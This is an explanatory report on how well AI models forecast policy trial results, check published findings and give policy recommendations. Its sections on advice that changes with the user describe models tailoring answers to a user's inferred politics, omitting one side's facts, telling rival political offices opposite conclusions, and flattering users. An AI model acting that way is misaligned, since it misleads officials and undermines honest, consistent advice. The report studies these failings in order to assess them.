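Uncertainty is the base rate (the share of all claims that replicate) multiplied by the share that don't. It measures how hard the task is and is highest when half the claims replicate. The other two parts are calculated by grouping claims to which the model gave the same probability. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's replication rate and the base rate, so it is high when a model separates findings that replicate from those that don't. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its replication rate.

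In this invented example, a model sorts claims into two equal groups. In the first row, its probabilities are exactly right. In the other rows, the model sorts claims just as well, but the replication rate in each group is 10 percentage points lower.

| Stated probabilities | Replication rates | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 40% | 70% and 40% | 0.2475 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.225 |
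| 70% and 40% | 60% and 30% | 0.2475 | 0.0225 | 0.0100 | 0.235 |
| 90% and 20% | 60% and 30% | 0.2475 | 0.0225 | 0.0500 | 0.275 |

The overconfident model in the last row scores worse than someone who says 50% every time, although it still gives the more reliable group higher probabilities. A funder could use its ranking to choose which findings to check first, but its probabilities would mislead an official deciding whether to rely on a particular finding.

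In the challenge, uncertainty was almost the same in all three rounds. Poor resolution explains the first round's results, since the claims the models rated highest replicated hardly more often than those they rated lowest. In the second round, resolution and calibration were much better. In the third, resolution fell modestly, but the Center thinks worse calibration may have mattered more. The teams had seen the earlier outcomes and may have expected about 55% of claims to replicate, as before, but only 46% did.

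That shift can't explain all of the poor scores. If every probability were 9 points too high, the calibration error would be about 0.008. That is enough to make a model with very little resolution score badly, but not one that separates claims as well as the model in the example. The Center also found that claims given the highest probabilities replicated much less often than predicted, so overconfidence probably hurt some teams' scores more than the base rate did.

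The third round's claims came from a project on health behaviour, while those in the first two came from SCORE. An adviser that has learned from one field could also do worse on questions about another. But with only 41 claims, chance alone could easily produce a 9-point drop in the replication rate, so one round is weak evidence of a real difference between the fields. The Center has announced a fuller analysis that will cover how far the entries improved on SCORE's automated methods.

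Vu and Faridani's statistical model is a tougher benchmark than predicting 50% every time. It predicts whether a study will replicate from the strength of the original evidence and the size of the replication, without using the paper's text. On 70 studies from three earlier projects, it had a Brier score of 0.216, compared with 0.220 for markets in which academics had bet on the results. The difference is tiny, but the markets took far more effort. An AI system that reads whole papers should beat this model on the same studies before anyone pays for it.

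### Combining people and machines

Combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones improved accuracy in the *Nature* study, so a similar combination might help here. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues tested this in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), using 30 SCORE claims from six fields. They trained trading programs, which weren't language models, on 402 earlier replications and let them bet on each claim, alone or alongside human researchers. The markets ran in 2023, before the replication results were public.

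Trading alone, the programs gave every claim a 61% to 76% chance of replicating. The average was 67% for the 17 claims that replicated and 66% for the 13 that failed, so the probabilities gave almost no indication of which claims would replicate. The programs in effect predicted that all 30 would, so their 57% accuracy is just the share that did and isn't evidence of skill.

Chakravorti and colleagues consider the approach promising, and the mixed markets had a lower mean absolute error in four of the six fields. But their final prices give a Brier score of 0.246, compared with 0.249 for the programs alone, and both are barely better than always saying 50%. The mixed markets classified 16 claims correctly, one fewer than the programs. For the 15 claims that people also traded without the programs, the Brier score was 0.244 for people alone and 0.258 for the mixed markets. With so few claims,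 these differences could be luck, but they provide no good evidence that adding the programs helped. A system with better resolution would be a fairer test of combining people and machines.

### Checking published analyses automatically

AI can also check a finding by reanalysing its original data, because the result may depend on how the researchers handled the data. SCORE's robustness study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel et al., 2026), had at least five analysts independently reanalyse each of 100 claims, each from a different study. Of these reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

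The effect sizes agreed less well, with only 34% of the reanalyses coming within 0.05 SD of the original effect. GPT-6 Astra's median forecast error in Vivalt's test was 0.053 SD, so the choice of analysis can change a result by as much as the typical error of a good forecast. However, the 100 studies used a mix of designs, and researchers have less freedom to choose how to analyze a trial when the analysis is pre-registered.

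In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, data and main claim from each of 180 SCORE studies. The model wrote and ran its own analysis five times for each study. It produced a usable effect size for 169 of them, reached the original conclusion in 80%, and came within 0.05 SD of the original effect in 24%. Two other models gave similar results.

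Claude reanalysed 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, and it reached the original conclusion in 95% of them, compared with 83% for the human analysts. The model may have followed the papers too closely, which would make it a poor check on their choices. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human reanalyses. Holtdirk and colleagues note that the human analysts had more freedom to choose their own methods. They also found that removing the methods section, or giving the model only the abstract, hardly changed how often it recovered the original effect. This is some evidence that it wasn't just copying the papers' methods, although it may have encountered the studies in training.

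Automated checks can cover far more papers than people can. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model on the published code and data of 4,452 articles from five leading economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. In 963 of the 1,908 articles where they tested sensitivity, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.)

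These counts may overstate the problem. A discrepancy in an appendix need not affect an article's conclusion, and an estimate near zero can easily change by more than 100%. But the checks can help a human reviewer decide where to look, and an official could ask for a check before relying on a single influential study. The main obstacle is access to data, which SCORE found available for only 24% of 600 papers.

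Reanalysis can find coding errors and results that depend on particular analysis choices, but it can't detect a lucky sample. In the tutoring example, a model that reanalyzed the data from a published trial would probably still find an effect of about 0.20 SD, because the data come from the lucky sample. To get closer to the true 0.10 SD, researchers would have to test new pupils, include the unpublished trials, or correct the estimate for selection as van Aert and colleagues do.

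## What models do when asked for a recommendation

The tests so far score forecasts or checks on published findings, but people who consult an AI system about policy usually want to know what to do. Trial results alone can't answer a question like "Should our state give poor families a guaranteed income?" because the answer also depends on values. Fluent advice rarely separates the forecast from the value judgments.

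### What people disagree about

A policy question is contested when people disagree about the policy's effects, about which outcomes matter, or about who should bear the cost. A rough formula for one person's judgment of a policy is

value = (w₁ × effect on outcome 1) + (w₂ × effect on outcome 2) + … − (c × cost)

where each w is how much the person cares about that outcome, and c is how much the person minds the burden on those who pay. Two people who agree on every effect may still reach opposite conclusions because their weights differ.

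Guaranteed income is a good example because it has a large trial. Two non-profits gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen low-income adults in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. The larger payment raised average household income by about 40%. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, report the results, which they revised in January 2026. Pathways to Work, a US government clearinghouse for evidence, gives the study's design its "high" rating. (OpenAI paid $24 million of the almost $40 million in transfers through the non-profit OpenResearch, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Sam Altman, who founded both organisations, has often said that people may need some form of basic income if AI takes their jobs.)

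| Dispute | What the trial found | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Will people stop working? | Employment fell by 4.1 percentage points and work by 1.3 hours a week | Whether a permanent payment would do more |
| Will they find better jobs or start businesses? | No improvement in job quality and no clear rise in new businesses | Gains that take longer than three years |
| Will they feel better? | Well-being and mental health improved in the first year, then fell back to the control group's level | Whether one better year is worth the money |
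| Is extra leisure a good thing? | Recipients used most of the time they gained for leisure | The whole dispute |
| Should taxpayers pay for it? | Each dollar lowered the household's other income by about 28 cents | Most of the dispute |

Given the trial's results, it is hard to argue that recipients will quit work in large numbers or that the payments will lead them to better jobs. People can still disagree about how much employment falls, because the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 7 percentage points. Recipients' partners also cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. Recipients spent most of the money on everyday goods and services, with smaller increases in spending on durable goods and education.

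Some results have more than one possible explanation. Recipients were 4.2 percentage points more likely to report a disability than the control group, where 31% did. They may have seen doctors more often and received more diagnoses, or they may have begun to think of themselves as disabled after working less. By the end of the trial, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The dispute over cost depends on the marginal value of public funds, which is the benefit to recipients divided by the net cost to the government. Vivalt and colleagues put it close to one. Suppose the government would have collected 20% tax on the 28 cents of lost income. It loses about 6 cents, so each $1 payment costs $1.06 and the ratio is about 0.94. Ignoring any harm from raising the taxes, the programme is worthwhile to anyone who thinks a dollar does at least 6% more good for a poor household than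 for the taxpayer who provides it. Many people disagree about whether it does, and a larger trial wouldn't settle the question. *Would a universal basic income (UBI) work?*, a review of reactions to the trial, describes broad agreement that these were the best data so far but disagreement about what to conclude from them.

The size of the payment matters too. Vivalt and colleagues cite a trial that gave low-income mothers $333 a month and found no effect on their employment. In a 2024 article by the news site The 19th, research director Elizabeth Rhodes compares asking whether cash is good to asking whether food is good. Trials can help answer questions about specific payment amounts, durations and recipients, so an AI system asked "does guaranteed income reduce work?" should ask for those details before answering.

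Many contested policies, such as interest rate changes, have few trials or none, so a model's record on trials may not carry over to them. A visa lottery can show how moving affects the winners, but not how a higher immigration quota affects wages, rents or elections in the receiving country. There is also some evidence that models do worse on contested questions in general.

### Slant in predicted effects

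Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, had 20 models predict the direction of effects published in leading economics and finance journals. In 1,056 of 10,490 cases, supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. For example, supporters of markets expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while supporters of intervention expect employment to hold up. Proprietary models were right on 61% of the contested cases and 75% of the others. (Experts may not do better on this kind of question. *EconCausal* (2025), which describes the underlying benchmark, reports that three economists scored 23% on one task, compared with 50% for proprietary models, but each economist answered only ten questions on it.)

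The models were also right more often when the published result suited supporters of intervention (70% on average) than when it suited supporters of markets (60%). The gap was 20 percentage points in health care and 15 in welfare and redistribution, but only 1 in trade. Seventeen of the 20 models showed the same pattern, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better when the result suited supporters of markets.

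Much of that gap need not be political. The published results favoured the interventionist side in 58% of these cases. A model that knew 30% of the answers and guessed the rest, choosing the interventionist side 58% of the time, would be right on about 70% of the cases that favoured that side and 60% of the others, which is almost exactly what Lee and colleagues found. Such a model would make equally many mistakes in each direction. The real models leaned towards the interventionist side on average, but much less than the gap in accuracy suggests. Their mistakes towards that side outnumbered those towards the market side by 2% of all mistakes among proprietary models and 7% among open models.

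### Choosing among social policies

*What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how six models advise non-profits on homelessness. Each scenario described a dilemma in Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend or Macau and offered four policies. In every city except Macau, two local experts ranked the policies in ten of the scenarios.

GPT-4.1 chose the same policy as the local experts 50% to 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The two experts agreed with each other half the time in Barcelona and Johannesburg, and in two cases out of ten in South Bend. The model therefore agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, though these figures are rough because there were so few scenarios.

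When GPT-4.1 and the experts disagreed, it was often about priorities. GPT-4.1 tended to choose protection from immediate physical danger, while the experts more often chose skills training, participation and ties to other people. For people living in their cars in South Bend, the model chose a monitored parking lot and the expert chose grants for making vehicles a route to stable rooms. Both choices are defensible, and agreement with an expert doesn't show whether a policy works.

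Le Coz and colleagues also tested three Barcelona dilemmas in a computer simulation of homeless people, and the model's choices met the simulated people's needs slightly better than the expert's did. But they used another language model to set how each policy would change the simulated people's behaviour, so the result depends on that model's assumptions about the policies' effects.

Other studies of recommendations have the same gap. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compared AI proposals for Chinese social security with those in ten research papers. It found DeepSeek-R1's proposals more innovative, with numerical targets and phased plans, but a plan with these features can still fail. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), models ranked real people seeking homeless services by priority. The rankings varied between runs and between models, and did not match the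 scoring systems that agencies use.

*Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) studied models' priorities by describing economic policies to them and varying the predicted outcomes, including growth, unemployment, inflation, inequality and government debt. The models' ratings showed how much weight they gave each outcome. They tended to prioritise employment, and Chupilkin concluded that they lean left on economic policy. A trial couldn't expose this lean as an error. But a finance ministry worried mainly about debt would be getting advice based on someone else's priorities, possibly without knowing it.

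### Advice that changes with the user

An adviser should take the user's values into account. If an official cares mostly about children in poverty, a recommendation on guaranteed income should reflect that, but the predicted fall in employment should stay the same whoever asks.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 450 US policy dilemmas. Each model read a neutral news item and gave its opinion. Some prompts also described the user's political group, and others stated the user's opinion. Three AI judges scored the answers from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

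All 13 models moved towards the politics that the description implied, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The effects of right-leaning and left-leaning descriptions differed by 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and by 4.0 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Llama 3.3 70B barely reacted to descriptions but strongly followed stated opinions, while Kimi K2.5 moved away from stated opinions. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore make Kimi K2.5 look fairly robust.

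The models' omissions may matter more to an official than their lean. The share of answers that omitted one side's facts rose from 9% to 20% when the prompt included a description of the user, and to 28% when it included a stated opinion. On guaranteed income, one user could read about the fall in employment and another about the better first year, and both answers would be accurate. Fu and colleagues set the models to reason as little as possible and asked for commentary rather than forecasts, so leading models may do better on a careful policy question.

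Sensitivity to the user also complicates the common finding that models lean left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models standard political questionnaires and changed only who was asking. The 30,990 responses did not fit a fixed ideology. Such questionnaires partly measure the model's inference about who is giving the test.

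*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) reports small tests of prompts that officials might write. In one, a policy analyst asks a model to answer emails from two German politicians' offices, which both ask what the evidence on regulating AI most strongly supports. The model wrote that the evidence favoured strong regulation in its reply to the centre-left office and caution in its reply to the centre-right office, with "medium" confidence each time. The emails also stated each office's concerns, so the politician's name wasn't the only difference. An analyst who gave the model only one of the emails would have had no sign that the other would get the opposite answer.

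Another test attributed the same argument for nuclear power to different Swiss organisations. The model rated its strength at 0.78 when it came from a university institute and 0.58 when it came from a foundation that opposes nuclear power, because the foundation was unlikely to have said it. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously when it comes from a former opponent. AlgorithmWatch, the organisation behind the tests, did not find such reversals every time. But it notes that training material for officials often recommends adding context such as the minister's name, which is the kind of detail that changed the answers.

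### Does the advice follow from the forecast?

Suppose two tutoring programmes cost the same and the user cares only about scores. If a model forecasts that the first will raise scores by 0.20 SD and the second by 0.10 SD, but recommends the second, its record as a forecaster is no reason to trust that recommendation. Evidence about a model's forecasts therefore applies to its recommendations only as far as they are consistent with those forecasts.

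*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with the choices they made under a given decision rule. The strongest models came closest to following the rule. The probability at which weaker models acted varied across equivalent wordings. This suggests that more capable models are more consistent, although the tasks did not involve choosing between social programmes.

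In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026), models and human experts rated how well people functioned and decided whether to grant them disability benefits. Neither group's decisions were significantly related to its own ratings. Models that expressed more willingness to admit mistakes were no more consistent.

Models may give better recommendations if they work out the consequences first. In *Economic World Model* (2026), a language model chose tax and pension policies either directly or after simulating several options, and simulating first led to better results. The goal was GDP in a simulated economy, so this shows that the model could use the simulator, but not that its policies would work in a real country.

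No published study appears to score AI recommendations directly against trial results. Researchers could do this with trials that compare several programmes. They would give a model the costs and a goal, ask which programme to fund, and measure how much worse its choice did than the best one. They could also ask the model for forecasts in a separate conversation, to learn whether bad advice came from a bad forecast or from ignoring a good one.

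### How officials use evidence and advice

Even good advice helps only if the person receiving it gives it the right weight. For someone who combines a prior belief with a new result, the standard rule is

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

k = (prior SD)² / [(prior SD)² + (standard error)²]

Suppose an official expects an effect of 0.20 SD, give or take 0.10, and a trial reports 0.05. If the trial's standard error is 0.05, k is 0.8 and the new estimate is 0.08. If the standard error is 0.20, k is 0.2 and the estimate should fall only to 0.17.

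In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested this at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Policymakers initially expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain, although they knew the programmes less well. Policymakers, aid staff and researchers all changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, and paid too little attention to confidence intervals. A person with these biases could expect an effect almost 10% larger than the rule implies, with an interval 31% narrower.

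This is a problem for AI forecasts, because their intervals are among their more useful features. Participants responded better to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of intervals. So it might help to tell an official that a forecast is worth about as much as a trial with 270 people, which is the rough figure for GPT-6 Astra on recent economics papers. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) also found that Brazilian mayors were willing to pay for evaluation results, changed their beliefs after seeing them, and valued larger studies more.

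In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) tested small financial incentives for opening college savings accounts, using emails to 734,070 people in Illinois. The incentives didn't work. State officials who ran similar programmes had been too optimistic, and those who learned the result became less keen both to expand the incentives and to run experiments. Such officials might like AI forecasts for the wrong reason, because a forecast can't embarrass anyone the way a failed trial can.

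Policymakers also give a lot of weight to local advice. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) found that they would accept a programme whose effect on enrolment was 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it. Most programmes raise enrolment by less than that. Policymakers may therefore give little weight to an accurate AI forecast when a local adviser disagrees with it.

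There is less evidence on whether officials defer too much to machines. Experiments with citizens and civil servants found no general tendency to follow an algorithm more than a human expert. In one experiment, 904 citizens were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. People can also rely on AI too little, like the students who would have made better forecasts by copying their chatbot.

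Flattery seems to do less damage than one might fear. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that AI advice generally made people's decisions less polarised. A more sycophantic AI weakened this benefit, but the information in the advice usually mattered more than the sycophancy. Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic version. However, they were not officials deciding on programmes, and an official whose minister already favours a policy may have stronger reasons to welcome agreement.

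Errors are harder to notice when they are omissions. Marsh observes that government guidance tells officials to review AI output but mostly doesn't explain how to spot a skewed answer whose facts are all correct. Checking each sentence of a one-sided briefing on guaranteed income would not reveal what it left out.

Governments already use these tools for policy work, but they have mostly published information about how much they use them. Redbox, a UK government chatbot that summarised documents and drafted briefings, had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025, but those figures don't show whether the briefings were accurate or changed any decision. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. It can also be hard to establish whether officials use chatbots at all. Germany's digital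 minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends an hour or two a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts, but when AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

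## How much of a policy decision to hand over

An official could use an AI forecast to find ideas worth testing or to decide which programmes to fund. Funding the wrong programme costs far more than testing a useless one, so a forecast may be accurate enough for choosing what to test but not for deciding what to fund. The table sets out four degrees of reliance.

| What the AI does | Accuracy it needs | What an error costs |
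|---|---|---|
| Suggests options to test | Good programmes must make the list, even if some bad ones do too | A wasted trial, or a good idea that nobody tries |
| Supplies a starting estimate | Sizes that are right on average, and intervals of the right width | Little, provided a trial follows |
| Ranks programmes for funding | The right order among programmes that compete for the same money, after costs | The gap in benefit between the best programme and the funded one |
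| Decides | All of this for the case at hand, plus the right weight on each outcome | The whole loss, for everyone the programme reaches, until somebody notices |

In Vivalt's test, the AI's errors were about half those of a rule that always predicts no effect, and its intervals were roughly the right width. These results mainly support using AI for starting estimates. They are weaker evidence for using it to rank programmes, because the questions covered many different outcomes, while a funder usually compares programmes with the same goal. They don't show whether AI can suggest good options, because researchers had already designed every programme in the test. A record of predicting trial results also can't show that a system gives each outcome the right weight.

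### A forecast, then a trial

In this invented case, a tutoring programme costs $100 per pupil, and a ministry considers that a fair price for a gain of 0.10 SD, so each 0.01 SD is worth $10. An AI system forecasts a true effect of 0.15 SD, with an 80% interval from −0.02 to 0.32. If the uncertainty follows a normal curve, its standard deviation is 0.17 / 1.28, or about 0.13 SD, and the programme has a 65% chance of being worth its cost. The expected effect is worth $150 per pupil, which leaves an expected net gain of $50 per pupil, equivalent to 0.05 SD.

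The ministry then runs a trial with 1,600 pupils, which finds an effect of 0.04 SD with a standard error of 0.05 SD. It can combine this result with the AI's forecast using the same updating rule as for officials' beliefs, with the forecast as the old estimate. Here k is 0.876, so the combined estimate is 0.054 SD, with a standard deviation of 0.047 SD. This gives the programme a 16% chance of being worth its cost. The ministry should drop it, because funding it would lose an expected $46 per pupil.

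A bad forecast has little effect on the combined estimate here. If the AI had forecast 0.25 SD instead of 0.15, the estimate would have been only about 0.012 SD higher. But the rule assumes that errors in the forecast and the trial are independent. That assumption fails if the AI read the results of a pilot and the ministry later adds the pilot's pupils to the trial data, because the combined estimate then counts the pilot twice.

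The forecast also changes how good the trial result has to be to justify adopting the programme. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020) show in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* that the best rule is to adopt a programme whenever the combined estimate exceeds the cost. Here, any trial result above 0.093 SD would be enough. A ministry that required a result significantly above 0.10 SD (one-sided test, 5% level) would need at least 0.18 SD. It would reject the programme after a result of 0.15 SD, even though the programme would then have an 86% chance of being worthwhile.

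### When a trial is worth paying for

A trial is useful only if it might change the decision. Abadie, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Value of Evidence-Based Decision Making*, show how to calculate its expected benefit before anyone runs it. Per pupil reached by the programme, this is

value of trial = s × [φ(z) − z × Φ(−z)]

s = γ² / √(γ² + σ²)

z = (gap between forecast and break-even effect) / s

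where γ is the standard deviation of the forecast's uncertainty, σ is the trial's standard error, φ and Φ are the height of the normal curve and the area to its left, as before, and s measures how far the trial is likely to move the estimate. In the example, s is 0.124 and z is 0.40. The trial has a 34% chance of making the ministry drop the programme, and its value is 0.028 SD, or $28 per pupil. If it costs $200,000, it pays for itself once the programme would reach about 7,000 pupils. For a smaller rollout, the ministry should act on the forecast alone.

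Learning the true effect exactly would be worth $32 per pupil. This figure is the expected value of perfect information, an upper limit on what any study can be worth (*Value of Information*, 2017). The 1,600-pupil trial provides about 90% of that value, and a 400-pupil trial would be worth $22. Abadie and colleagues found similarly diminishing returns in data from 8,821 medical trials, where halving the variance of every estimate raised the value of the evidence by only 12%.

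The usual method of choosing a sample size leaves out these values. Azevedo and colleagues give the example of a firm with 1,000 shops and an idea that will probably lower revenue. A standard power calculation gives a sample of 890 shops. If testing in all 1,000 would cost 1% of revenue, the best choice is to test in 110, which yields an expected profit of 0.16% of revenue. Following the power calculation and the usual significance test instead loses 0.54%. When testing is very cheap, the two approaches give fairly similar profits.

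The table applies the formula to other situations, each with a $200,000 trial and a standard error of 0.05 SD.

| Situation | Value of the trial per pupil | Rollout needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 0.15 SD, as above | $28 | 7,000 pupils |
| Same forecast, but the AI's intervals are too narrow | $55 | 3,600 pupils |
| Forecast of 0.40 SD, equally uncertain | $0.32 | 620,000 pupils |
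| A second trial, after the first found 0.04 SD | $1.05 | 190,000 pupils |

In the second row, the forecast's true uncertainty is 0.20 SD instead of 0.13, so its "80%" intervals contain the true effect only about 60% of the time. GPT-5.1's intervals were nearly that bad in Vivalt's test. A ministry with 5,000 pupils that trusted the intervals would skip a trial worth about $275,000 to it. Overconfidence matters much less once the trial is done. After a result of 0.04 SD, the programme's chance of being worthwhile is 14% if the forecast's uncertainty is 0.20 SD and 16% if it is 0.13 SD.

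Intervals can also be too wide for this purpose if, like those in Vivalt's test, they include the trial's sampling noise. Suppose a model expects a trial with a standard error of 0.10 SD and gives an interval from −0.06 to 0.36 for its result. The standard deviation is 0.21 / 1.28, or 0.164, and removing the noise leaves

√(0.164² − 0.10²) = 0.13 SD

That gives an interval from −0.02 to 0.32 for the true effect, the same interval as in the example. A ministry that skipped this step would value its own trial at $41 per pupil instead of $28. The ministry should state the planned sample size in its question, because the amount of noise to remove depends on it.

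A trial that delays the programme by a year also costs that year's pupils an expected gain of $50 each. Making up for that loss takes nearly two later years of pupils, at $28 each. A ministry that can't reach every school in the first year anyway can avoid most of the loss by drawing lots to decide which schools go first.

A ministry that doesn't trust the AI's interval at all can use a method that needs no forecast. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) proposes reporting an "A-value", the highest price at which a further trial is still worth running. The calculation uses an existing estimate and its standard error, and guards against the worst case instead of averaging over a forecast. Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied it to 42 evaluations of cash transfers, assuming a $10 million rollout and a follow-up as precise as the original. The mean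 A-value was about $310,000, but the median was $3,500, and a follow-up costing $500,000 was worthwhile for only three programmes.

By the same method, waiting until a result is significant at the usual 5% level makes sense only if a repeat trial is almost free. With the tutoring programme's figures, a $200,000 repeat would be cheap enough only if the programme were being rolled out to about 2.7 million pupils.

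### Why the top forecasts disappoint

When a ministry funds the programmes with the highest forecasts, it tends to pick those the AI has overestimated. Suppose the true effects of 20 programmes average 0.05 SD, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the forecasts typically miss by 0.12 SD in either direction. On average, the highest forecast will be about 0.34 SD, but that programme's true effect will be only about 0.17 SD. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes the same problem, known as the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse, in experiments.

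The remedy is to shrink each forecast towards the average. The updating rule does this if the average is used as the old estimate, the forecast as the new result, and the forecast's typical error as the standard error. In the example, k is 0.41, and the forecast falls from 0.34 SD to 0.17 SD. If the ministry needs an effect of 0.20 SD to cover the cost, the original forecast would justify the purchase, but the corrected one does not.

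Shrinking every forecast by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged, but forecasts usually differ in reliability, and less reliable ones should shrink more. Suppose one programme has a forecast of 0.30 SD with a typical error of 0.20, and another has 0.22 SD with a typical error of 0.05. The forecasts shrink to 0.10 and 0.19 SD, so the ministry should prefer the second programme, even though its original forecast was lower.

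Leading models may need much less correction. The slopes of 0.86 to 0.90 in Vivalt's test imply that a programme forecast to beat the average by 0.20 SD would beat it by 0.17 or 0.18, so shrinking by 0.41 would overcorrect seriously. But those slopes come from pooling many kinds of study. The slope among ten tutoring programmes could be much lower, and the ministry can find out only from earlier trials of similar programmes. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that this kind of correction is sensitive to the assumed distribution of true effects, perhaps especially when people have already selected the winners.

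The ministry doesn't always need to correct its estimates. Berman and colleagues distinguish overestimating the winner from choosing the wrong one. In their simulations, the uncorrected estimates did best at choosing the right treatment, because a correction that doesn't change the ranking can't improve the choice. Correction matters when the ministry has to know whether the winner justifies its price. But removing the bias often makes an estimate noisier, sometimes so noisy that nobody can say with confidence whether the winner beats the existing programme.

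The ministry needs new data to check the winning policy. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes how random errors in a policy's favour count twice when analysts use the same historical data to choose the policy and to evaluate it.

### Choosing what to test by the upper end

The best programme to fund today may not be the best one to test. Suppose two programmes would each break even with a gain of 0.10 SD.

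| | Forecast | 80% interval | Expected gain if funded now | Expected gain with a trial first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar programme | 0.15 SD | 0.10 to 0.20 | $50 per pupil | $50 per pupil |
| Unusual programme | 0.10 SD | −0.15 to 0.35 | $0 | $75 per pupil |

The last column leaves out the cost of the trial. Uncertainty about the unusual programme is an advantage only if the ministry runs a trial, because it can then drop the programme if it fails and expand it if it does very well.

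An agency can find such programmes by ranking them by the 90th percentile of the forecast instead of the mean. Vivalt found that this would replace 21% to 40% of the choices in the top tenth, depending on the model and the period, so an agency that asks only for a best guess would miss many of the candidates with the most potential. However, Vivalt's percentiles include sampling noise, so a small planned study can rank highly just because its result is likely to be erratic. An agency should remove that noise before ranking, and should use the upper percentile to decide which programmes to test rather than which to fund.

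Past studies can also help design the trial. Zhiheng You (2026), in *Using Prior Studies to Design Experiments*, uses the spread of earlier results to decide how many people in each group should get the programme. Only the uncertainty about each group matters if the aim is to measure the average effect, but the expected effects matter too if the aim is a better decision about adopting the programme. AI forecasts could fill in where there are few earlier studies, though You's method doesn't use such forecasts.

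### The case for relying on forecasts

Officials often have to decide without a trial of the programme in question. Vivalt argues that in such cases AI forecasts "only need to improve on human forecasts". An official who refuses to use a model still relies on a forecast, usually a private guess that nobody writes down or scores. Such guesses can be badly wrong, like the practitioners' prediction that gym nudges would work about 15 times better than they did.

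The formula for valuing a trial also applies to forecasts. Suppose the ministry knows only that tutoring programmes have an average effect of 0.10 SD, with a standard deviation of 0.18, so that funding one would be expected only to break even. A forecast that reduces the uncertainty to 0.13 SD costs almost nothing and is worth about $50 per pupil, which the ministry would lose if it accepted only trial evidence.

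Vivalt also asks what trials add to research when they only modestly change what people expected, and whether economists should attempt more ambitious projects. An agency could, for example, rely on forecasts instead of a trial for the fifth variation of a reminder letter, and spend the savings on trials of programmes without close precedents.

Nobody has yet compared current models with a good human panel on the same new field trials, which is the weak point in this argument. The case is strong for an official who would otherwise guess alone, but still open for a foundation that could easily ask 30 experts.

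### The case against

Batistoni and colleagues studied single trials because "accuracy averaged across studies offers little guidance" on whether to trust a prediction for one of them. They draw a comparison to biology, where programs that predict which proteins interact look far better when a test pair includes a protein from the training data. An AI system could similarly do very well on familiar programmes and fail on an unfamiliar one.

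Taken literally, this objection would rule out most advice, since doctors and engineers also rely on averages over earlier cases. It is right when the new case differs from those in the record. The ministry should then assume a larger forecast error than the record suggests, which makes a trial more valuable, as in the second row of the table of trial values. If a programme resembles many in the record, the average is a reasonable guide.

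Shared errors are a more serious problem, because they grow as more agencies use the same model. If 20 agencies consult different advisers about similar programmes, some advisers will be too optimistic and others too pessimistic, so their errors partly cancel. With a typical error of 0.12 SD and a correlation of 0.3 between advisers' errors, the average error across the agencies is about 0.07 SD. If all 20 use one model, it is 0.12 SD. The agencies may also all fund the same programme, in which case none of them can show the others that the alternative works better. Bickley similarly warns that agreement generated by a model can mask useful disagreement between experts. But a shared error is easier to correct, because one agency that discovers it can warn the other 19.

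If a model's forecasts do well, agencies may also stop running trials. Models learn from trials, and trials are the only way to check their forecasts of effects. Without them, agencies won't find out when a new model or a change in the economy makes the forecasts worse. An agency that cancels a trial keeps the savings, but everyone who uses the model loses the evidence, so each agency has an incentive to leave the trials to others.

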